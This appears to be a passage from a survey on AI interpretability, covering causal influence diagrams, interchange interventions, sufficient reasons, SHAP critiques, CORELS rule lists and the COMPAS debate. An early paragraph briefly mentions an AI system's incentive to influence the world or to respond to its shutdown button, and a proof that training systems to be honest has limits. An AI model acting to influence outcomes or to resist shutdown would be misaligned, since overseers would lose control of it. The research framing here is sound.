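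A related test shows which facts an optimal decision must respond to. In a hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attend, and the school affects their grades, but gender has no effect on grades. The best predictor won't use gender, but it will respond to race through the school, even though race isn't one of its inputs. Withholding the school removes the incentive to respond to race, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. The same kind of incentive can be desirable, as when an AI system should respond to its shutdown button.

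Researchers have also applied these diagrams to other questions in AI safety. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) examines whether a question-answering system has an incentive to influence the world through its answers instead of just predicting events. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome and finds that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagrams to prove a limit on training AI systems to be honest.

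The path test is most useful for ruling incentives out, because no choice of numbers can create an incentive where there is no path. If there is a path, the incentive may be strong, weak or absent, and the graph cannot show which. The test also applies to optimal decisions, which a trained system may not make. Its results depend on the arrows being right, and Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams with identical probabilities, only one of which represents the incentives correctly. They note that designers often know many of the arrows because they chose the system's inputs and reward themselves, but this doesn't tell them how posts affect people.

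### Looking for a causal model inside a neural network

Researchers can change any number inside a neural network and run it again, whereas they can rarely intervene so freely in the world. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses such interventions to test whether a network implements a simple causal model.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. In one causal model of this network, it first adds x and y, stores the partial sum somewhere, and then adds z. A researcher can test this hypothesis with an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and copies the internal state from the place where the partial sum should be, then runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and pastes the copied state into the same place. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network and the causal model agree for every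 such swap, including swaps at the place that should hold z, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report how often the two agree.

An older method is to train a small model, called a probe, to read the partial sum from the network's internal state. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information, whereas a swap changes the output only if the state affects it. Geiger and colleagues compared two networks on a difficult test of logical relations between sentences. One, based on the language model BERT, got 88% right and partly matched a causal model of the logic. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. But correct answers don't guarantee a match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every question correctly but fails some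 swaps.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Swapping either neuron changes both p and q, but the sum of the two neurons depends only on p, so a researcher can swap p by changing that sum. *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the network's internal states to find such combinations. The paper tested it on a network that saw two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or both differed. No grouping of individual neurons fit the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results, but a rotation did.

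### Matching any network to any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, one can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
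- Different inputs always produce different internal states.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption means that the input can be recovered from the internal state it produces. A complicated enough mapping can therefore compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and put the network into a state that produces this answer. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm, rather than the network.

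Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tried to match a simple algorithm for this task to language models of several sizes. Flexible mappings gave perfect agreement even on untrained models with random weights, whereas rotations came close to perfect agreement only after training.

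Allowing only simple mappings does not always solve this problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately looked for a rule that English doesn't have, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. The mapping made the language model appear to follow this rule by combining a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that makes the next verb plural.

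The same method seemed to find something more plausible, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B. But deleting the part of the internal state that supposedly held the carry lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use that part, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

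Swaps can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often do this. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, the swap may activate a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer but that the network never normally uses. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which swaps produce the expected answer through the network's normal mechanism.

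In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the 2025 theorem and compare it to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program. In their view, even a contrived mapping shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives real control over the output. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. The flexible mappings in the mango task failed this test when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

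There is some evidence that the variables that cause a language model's output can also help predict whether it will answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that predictions based on these variables were better than those from methods that ignore what causes the output.

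This is a good reply, but it means that passing the swap test is not enough to show how a network works. The new inputs also have to be quite different from the old ones. The mapping for the carried 1 worked well on additions it had not been trained on, and only the deletion test cast doubt on it.

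## Exact reasons for a model's decision

Swapping internal states can show how a network computes its output. A simpler question is which input values were enough to determine a particular decision, regardless of how the model works internally. This question has an exact answer for any model with a fixed list of inputs, though finding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Sufficient reasons

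Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has an income and a job, or has a guarantor. Ana has all three. Her guarantor alone is enough for the bank to grant the loan, whatever her income and job. Her income and job are also enough together, but neither is enough alone. Ana therefore has two sufficient reasons, {guarantor} and {income, job}. Ben has an income and a job but no guarantor, so his only sufficient reason is {income, job}. Carla has an income but no job and no guarantor. The bank turns her down, and the sufficient reason is {no job, no guarantor}.

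Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define the idea formally under the name "PI-explanation". Let f be the model's decision function and x an input. A set z of values taken from x is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

- f(x*) = f(x) for every input x* that contains z, and
- no smaller part of z has this property.

The second condition means that nothing can be dropped from z, not that z is the shortest reason. Ana's {income, job} qualifies even though {guarantor} is shorter. A program can find a sufficient reason the same way it finds a justification in an ontology, by trying to drop each value in turn. It ends with {income, job} if it tries to drop Ana's guarantor first, and with {guarantor} if it tries her income first.

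One can also ask what would have changed the decision. Ana would lose the loan if her guarantor withdrew and she also lost either her income or her job, so the minimal changes are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, job}. Each of her sufficient reasons must share a value with both of these sets, since otherwise one could reverse the decision while leaving the reason intact. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every such change. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) traces this result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

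The definition covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. If everyone with a job has an income, Ben's job alone is enough to guarantee the decision, but his income stays in the reason because the definition also covers applicants with a job and no income.

### Turning a Bayesian network into a diagram

A Bayesian network produces a probability, but with a threshold it becomes a function from inputs to yes or no. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university that admits applicants whose probability of admission, according to a simple Bayes model, is at least 50%. The model has four yes-or-no features: work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam, and being a first-time applicant. The decisions for all 16 possible applicants come down to this:

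- With both experience and good grades, the applicant gets in.
- With neither, the applicant is rejected.
- With only one of them, the applicant gets in only by passing the exam and applying for the first time.

The decision on an applicant with all four features has three sufficient reasons: experience and grades; experience, exam and first application; and grades, exam and first application. These reasons are not obvious from the network's probabilities.

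A program converts the network into such a diagram by building a tree of tests one feature at a time and merging branches that lead to the same decisions from there on. For example, the probability of admission is 12% after the answers "experience, poor grades" and 14% after "no experience, good grades". Each combination of the two remaining answers leads to the same decision in both cases, so the branches merge. The diagram then needs five tests, compared with 15 in the full tree. It reproduces every decision but drops the probabilities, so an applicant at 56% looks the same as one at 99.7%.

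*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) introduced this method for simple Bayes models, and Shih and colleagues extended it to a broader class of tree-shaped networks. They also proved that compiling even a simple Bayes model is NP-hard. For a simple Bayes model with n yes-or-no features, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). For the broader class, the limit is 2^(3n/4). Some models compile well in practice, such as one that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its diagram has 630 nodes, while the full tree would have 65,535 tests. But for a model with 100 features, about as many as Pathfinder had, 2^(n/2) is over a million billion. Diagrams can be far smaller than the limit, but this isn't guaranteed.

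Exact reasons can also be long and numerous. The model correctly classified one congressman as a Republican, and there were 30 sufficient reasons for this decision, the shortest of which contained nine votes. A person who sees only one of the 30 could easily mistake it for the whole explanation. Shih and colleagues also offer a shorter kind of explanation, which is that the congressman could have changed four of his seven yes votes to no and still been classified as a Republican. This is easier to understand, but it doesn't cover changes to his no votes.

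### Models built to answer questions cheaply

Instead of compiling a finished network, one can build a model from the start so that certain questions stay cheap. Probabilistic circuits do this. A circuit computes a probability by passing numbers through sums and products. For the sprinkler and rain in the pavement network, it could be

P(sprinkler, rain) = 0.5 × P(sprinkler | dry) × P(rain | dry) + 0.5 × P(sprinkler | wet) × P(rain | wet)

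Replacing both sprinkler factors with 1 gives the probability of rain alone, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. This shortcut relies on the two restrictions that *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) calls the most important. Decomposability requires the factors in a product to concern different variables, and smoothness requires the terms in a sum to concern the same variables. If a circuit satisfies both, computing such a probability takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

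Finding the most probable combination is harder. Here it is "sprinkler off, no rain", which contributes 0.18 in each season, for a total of 0.36. Taking the best combination in each season and choosing between them would miss it. The best is "sprinkler on, no rain" in the dry season and "sprinkler off, rain" in the wet season. Each contributes 0.27 in that season, but only 0.29 in total. This shortcut becomes valid if the circuit is also deterministic, meaning that for any given input at most one term of each sum is above zero. Treating the season as one of the inputs would make this circuit deterministic. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) reviews which questions can be answered efficiently under each restriction.

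*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) lists Bayesian networks with low treewidth among the many models that fit the circuit framework. Inference can still be hard, because converting an arbitrary network into a circuit can take exponential time. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes circuits as simplified neural networks with restricted units and connections, and uses them to predict several bytes of text at once. A program can get exact answers from such a circuit, but its parts may not have names and a person may not be able to follow it.

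### What a path through a decision tree leaves in

Sufficient reasons are useful even for decision trees, because the path from the root to the decision can include conditions that the decision doesn't need. Take a tree for "A or B" that tests A first. If A is 1, the answer is yes; otherwise the tree tests B. An input with A = 0 and B = 1 follows the path "A is 0, B is 1, so yes", but the only sufficient reason is B = 1. Someone reading the path could also think that A = 0 counted in favour of yes, when A = 1 would have produced a yes immediately.

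The path is an accurate trace and guarantees the decision, but it contains a test that the decision doesn't need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the number of unneeded tests can be arbitrarily large. Any tree that computes "at least one of these m inputs is 1" has a path on which the first m − 1 inputs tested are 0 and the last is 1. That path has m tests, but the last input's value alone is enough to explain the decision.

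They also measured how many paths contain unnecessary features. The average was 32.1% in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce understandable trees, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older tool. In trees that other researchers had published as "optimal" and "sparse", between 55% and 75% of paths were affected. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path that tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction. In a deep tree for thyroid data, they reduced a path with 40 tests to reasons with five or six features.

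Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretable means having short explanations. This seems too harsh, given their own algorithms. A sufficient reason has to rule out every path that leads to a different decision. In the "A or B" tree, the only path to "no" is A = 0, B = 0, so B = 1 is a sufficient reason for "yes". A program can check every path quickly. This took an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree. It is therefore sensible to shorten the path before showing it to anyone, especially a doctor, who might otherwise investigate a symptom that made no difference to the decision.

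### Which models are hard to explain?

The usual ranking puts decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and neural networks at the other. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested it by asking how much computation it takes to answer questions about each kind of model. In this table, "fast" means polynomial time:

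| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only these values are known, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

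No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder than those.

All four questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, and three are harder for networks than for linear models, which supports the usual ranking. Counting is #P-complete for both linear models and networks, but it is easier for linear models because a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the view that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Under a further assumption about complexity, and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

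Neither trees nor linear models are clearly easier to explain. The bank's rule is also a linear model, which grants the loan if 5 × guarantor + 3 × income + 2 × job is at least 5. To find the shortest reason for Ana's decision, a program takes her values in order of how strongly they support the decision, and stops when the rest cannot overturn it. Her guarantor contributes 5, so the program stops after that one value. For a tree, a program can quickly drop unnecessary tests from a path, but the result may not be the shortest reason. Finding the shortest is NP-complete, so no fast method is known.

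Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern the worst case and depend on the choice of questions. They also measure computation relative to the size of the model, which favors decision trees. A linear model that answers yes when at least 21 of 41 inputs are yes needs only 41 equal weights and a threshold. A decision tree for the same task has at least two million endpoints, because every path must check at least 21 inputs. Explaining one of that tree's decisions is fast relative to its size, but the tree is not easier to understand than the linear model. The results also measure only the computer's work. A program can quickly find the shortest reason for a decision by a linear model with 10,000 weights, but that reason might contain thousands of values.

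### The dispute over Shapley scores

Most people explain a model's decision without computing sufficient reasons, often by using SHAP, the method that the hospital doctors preferred to a Bayesian network's explanation. SHAP gives each input a score, using a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the worth of a set of inputs is the model's average output when those inputs keep their actual values and the others vary. An input's score is the average change in worth when it joins the set, taken over every order in which the inputs could join.

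Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two inputs and these outputs:

| | Input 2 is 0 | Input 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Input 1 fixes this output alone, and input 2 makes no difference. The SHAP scores are:

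- Input 1: if it joins first, the average output rises from 0.75 to 1. If it joins second, the average falls from 1.25 to 1. The changes are +0.25 and −0.25, so the score is 0.
- Input 2: if it joins first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1.25. If it joins second, it stays at 1. The changes are +0.5 and 0, so the score is 0.25.

The input that settled the output gets nothing, and the input that made no difference gets all the credit.

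Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. They describe a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs whose one irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can also get a value of zero. SHAP usually estimates Shapley values, but these results concern the exact values, so better estimates would not help.

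SHAP can fairly be defended as a summary of average effects. In the two-input example, input 2 changes the output by 2 whenever input 1 is 0, so it does matter to the model in general. SHAP averages over such cases, while sufficiency concerns only inputs that share the given values. This defence doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what decided her own case and takes the scores as the answer.

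It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains how to construct the counterexamples by choosing a tree in which the influential inputs are obvious, then setting its outputs so that the SHAP scores are wrong. These counterexamples refute a general claim that SHAP ranks inputs by relevance, but they do not show that scores from an ordinary medical or credit model are usually misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such functions to future research.

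The fault lies in SHAP's choice of game, not in Shapley's formula. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, points out that one must choose a game before applying the formula, and SHAP's choice is the average output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the formula and changes the game. One suitable choice is to make a set of inputs worth 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, this correctly gives input 1 a score of 1 and input 2 a score of 0. However, this game requires finding out which sets are sufficient, and Barceló and colleagues showed that checking even a single set is coNP-complete for neural networks. *Shapley Revisited* adds that counting the sufficient reasons of each size is intractable for almost any interesting kind of classifier.

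### How far exact reasons reach in neural networks

For an image classifier, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the classification whatever the other pixels are. The usual methods weaken this guarantee by letting the other pixels vary only within a limited range. Finding a reason can still be slow, because the obvious procedure tries to release pixels one at a time, and each attempt requires a proof that no permitted change to the released pixels alters the classification. Even a small image has hundreds of pixels, and each proof can take a long time.

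*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed by first replacing the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set of pixels sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the resulting reason contains too many pixels, the program restores some of the network's detail and tries again, until no pixel can be dropped. A user can stop early with a reason that is sufficient but longer than necessary. In the paper's experiments, this approach found minimal sufficient reasons much more efficiently than traditional methods.

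*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by calculating bounds instead of exact results. Suppose a score is 5a + b − c, where a is fixed at 1 and b and c can be anything from 0 to 1. The score must lie between 4 and 6, so if a positive score means "yes", a is sufficient and both b and c can be left out of the reason at once. Such bounds are quick to compute but can be too wide. For example, a program that treats the two terms of b − b as unrelated will calculate a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. The method may therefore keep pixels that the decision does not need. *FAME* estimates how far each reason could be from a minimal one, partly by searching for changes that reverse the decision. On medium-sized to large networks, its reasons were shorter than those of an earlier method, VERIX+, and took less time to find.

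An exact list of pixels can still be hard to interpret, so *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) looks instead for sufficient and minimal sets of concepts, taken from a layer inside the network. Its guarantees hold only if this layer is linear and the output of the layer before it is bounded. Superposition is a problem here too, because if a neuron responds to several unrelated features, a reason that mentions it has no clear meaning, even though the proof still holds. The paper leaves transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, for future work.

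## Rules and decision trees learned from data

Computing exact reasons for a neural network's decisions is slow, and the reasons can be too long to read. For some problems, one can instead train a model small enough to read in full. Its rules may look like MYCIN's, but a program learns them from past cases, so they don't have to be elicited from an expert. Such a model may be less accurate, and it has little value unless people can do something useful with it.

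### Learning a rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds the best such list for a set of data. They tried it on the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This was a typical result:

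1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The best list is the one with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the final "otherwise" does not count as a rule. The user chooses λ. Here it was 0.005, so an extra rule had to remove at least half a percentage point of errors to earn its place.

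CORELS chooses from a fixed set of conditions, in this case about 122, each combining at most two facts such as age and sex. Even so, there are 25 billion lists of up to five rules, and checking every list of up to ten would take 21 million years. The program avoids this by building lists one rule at a time and discarding beginnings that cannot lead to the best list. Later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because the first rule that applies to a case decides how it is classified. A list's score is the share of people it misclassifies plus 0.005 for each rule, and lower scores are better. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, so it scores 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.35. If another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 34%, every list with that beginning will score at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so the program can discard them all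 without checking them.

Two other shortcuts greatly reduce the search. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they leave the same cases for later rules, so the program needs to extend only the more accurate one. If people with identical records had different outcomes, any list must get some of them wrong, so the program can count those errors in advance. Without this second shortcut, the search on the Florida data was still far from finished after two hours. With all its shortcuts, CORELS took about 36 seconds on a laptop and examined 28 million unfinished lists. It usually found the best list in about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better.

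The proof is complete once no unfinished lists remain, and Angelino and colleagues call it a certificate of optimality. It guarantees only that the list is optimal among those made from these conditions, with this λ, on the training data. A different kind of model might still do better, and the list might do worse on new people. If the optimal list performs badly, the certificate rules out the search as the cause, so the fault must lie in the data, the conditions or the choice of a short list. Proving optimality can become impractical when there are many closely related features.

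### Trees and scoring systems

Most programs that learn decision trees are greedy. CART, published in 1984, picks the single test that best separates the classes, then repeats this within each branch. This method can fail when features matter only in combination. Suppose a case is positive if exactly one of A and B is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either A or B alone leaves both branches half positive and half negative. Since neither test improves the separation, a greedy program may test an irrelevant feature first, whereas a search over whole trees will find the right tree.

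Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best decision tree is NP-complete, so practical programs must either use bounds to narrow the search, as CORELS does for rule lists, or accept a tree that may not be the best. The method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) tries all combinations of tests near the root and makes greedy choices further down, where they do less harm.

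It isn't clear that optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that optimal trees were smaller and, on average, more accurate, but that careful tuning was essential. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which used 79 classification data sets, found that greedy trees were slightly more accurate than those from GOSDT, an optimal method that took about 100 times as long to train. But GOSDT's trees were much smaller. Size is therefore the better reason to use optimal trees, although even a small tree can have paths with unnecessary tests.

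Scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, are simpler still. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that the program RiskSLIM learned from data to predict arrest within three years of release. People get one point if they are aged 18 to 24 at release and one if they have at least two prior arrests, and lose one if they are 40 or older. Two other terms concern their arrest record. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The risk is 50% for a score of 1 and 88.1% for a score of 3. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

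RiskSLIM searches for integer coefficients from −10 to 10 that minimise prediction error plus a penalty for each nonzero coefficient. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model is simpler, but Rudin warns that this tends to reduce accuracy.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Courts in the United States use the commercial tool COMPAS to predict reoffending when they decide on bail and parole. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On the part of the Florida data not used for training, CORELS's rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other learning algorithms, including large collections of trees, and found no statistically significant differences.

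None of these results is impressive. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison shows that COMPAS had no advantage in accuracy to justify its secrecy, but not that three rules are good enough to decide who goes to jail.

The rule lists also had the same racial disparity as COMPAS, wrongly predicting a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. No optimal list used race when it was among the possible conditions. But Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had more prior offences, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Reading the list lets people see where the disparity comes from and argue about whether courts should use prior offences in this way, but it doesn't make the list fair.

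Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argues that people should use models like these for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree only 90% of the time, the simpler model gets the original's prediction wrong for one person in ten, and a user can't tell which people are affected.

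An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while relying on different information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other information correlated with race, combined in a way that the journalists' model could not reproduce.

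This argument does not apply to all explanations. A sufficient reason is a proved fact about the original model, so it cannot disagree with it. Rudin's other objections still hold, because they concern how people work with a model they can't see:

- COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take account of it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.
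- If clerks make independent errors in 1% of 130 entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one. A mistake in a three-rule list is much easier to spot.

COMPAS is an odd example of a black box, however. As Rudin acknowledges, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The case is therefore a strong argument against secret formulas, but it is less relevant to neural networks, which remain hard to understand even when their weights are public.

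Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since regulators would not have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal.

### Many models that are almost equally good

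Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because a data set usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, known as its Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines this set for trees as every tree whose score, errors plus a penalty, is within a chosen margin of the best score. If the best tree scores 0.35 and the margin is 2%, the set contains every tree that scores at most 0.357. Rudin argues that when a Rashomon set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains a simple model. As evidence that these sets are often large, Rudin notes that very different learning algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

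This makes a simple model likely in some domains but doesn't guarantee one in any particular case. The argument is most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on factors missing from the data, as reoffending does, because the data then contain little that only a complicated model could capture. It is much weaker for tasks such as recognising a bird in a photograph, where nearly all the necessary information is in the image but in a complicated form.

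A large Rashomon set also lets people choose among models. A doctor could reject a tree that relies on an implausible symptom and pick another that predicts just as well. Finding these alternatives has taken a great deal of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses orders of magnitude less of both and regularly recovers almost the whole set for small trees.

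But when there are so many good models, a person's prediction can depend on which one is used. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on overlapping portions of the Florida data. Seven runs produced the list above or an equivalent one. The other three added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get a different prediction depending on which portion of the data the program used. Either list would give a clear reason for its prediction, but would not explain why the court should use that list rather than the other.

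### How small models compare with the best

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data, in which each column has a meaning, such as age or income. Rudin says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data. *XNNTab* (2025) includes a small test of this on seven data sets, using macro F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The strongest black box overall was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The better of two simple models, a single decision tree and logistic regression (a simple weighted sum), came within about 0.04 of XGBoost on five of the data sets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

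Complex models also performed best in larger comparisons. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. The best neural networks matched or beat methods like XGBoost when the researchers tuned them and combined several versions. On small data sets, foundation models did best. These are pretrained neural networks that can make predictions about a new table without further training. Combinations of different kinds of model did best overall. TabArena started with three foundation models and had seven by May 2026, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

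TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another, not by how much. A method that always wins by a tiny margin gets a very high rating. For a bank or hospital, the useful figure is the size of the gap on its own data, and the *XNNTab* results suggest that this gap varies a lot.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is harder to interpret than a three-rule list but easier than a black box. It learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results. A person can inspect each curve, such as how predicted risk changes with age, but can't easily work through a whole prediction by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods and found that EBMs were clearly the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead, and the other methods' results were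 mostly hard to tell apart.

Small models do not work directly on images. A tree tests one feature at a time, and a single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues more generally that such tests limit trees on very large data sets with poorly defined features. CORELS's developers say it isn't meant for raw images either.

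One way around this is to use a neural network to identify named concepts in the image and a decision tree to classify the image from those concepts. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) tried this on bird photographs in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*. Their tree uses at most eight tests to reach a decision and passes difficult cases to a black box. The combined system was as accurate as one that replaced the tree with a neural network of 60,000 parameters, and the tree classified 57% of the images. For those images, anyone can follow the steps from concepts to species. Neural networks still classify the other 43% and recognize the concepts in every image.

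For images, Rudin proposed a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and bases its answer on the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The comparison determines the answer, so it is not a post-hoc explanation, but most of the network that computes the similarities is as hard to interpret as it was in the original.

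No short rule list or small tree performs nearly as well as a large language model at writing, translation or long programming tasks. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so text has no ready-made variable comparable to the age column in a table. Rudin's argument may be right about bail decisions and many medical risk scores, but it does not provide a small replacement for the AI systems that now cause the most concern.

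### Do people understand small models better?

The format in which people see a model affects how well they can use it, and the best format probably depends on the question they need to answer. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave users the same kinds of problem in different formats. Users were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes. However, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes another experiment in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both tables and trees when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action.

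*Visualizing Rule Sets* also reports a disadvantage of rule lists, the type of model CORELS produces. People interpreted them more slowly and less accurately than separate if-then rules. This makes sense because someone reading the third rule in a list also has to remember that the first two did not apply.

The length of a rule set also affects how easily people can use it. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues ran experiments in which people used sets of rules to answer questions, such as whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same terms appeared. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, found that almost every kind of complexity slowed people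 down, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. A review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), reports that longer explanations also led to less accurate answers and lower ratings.

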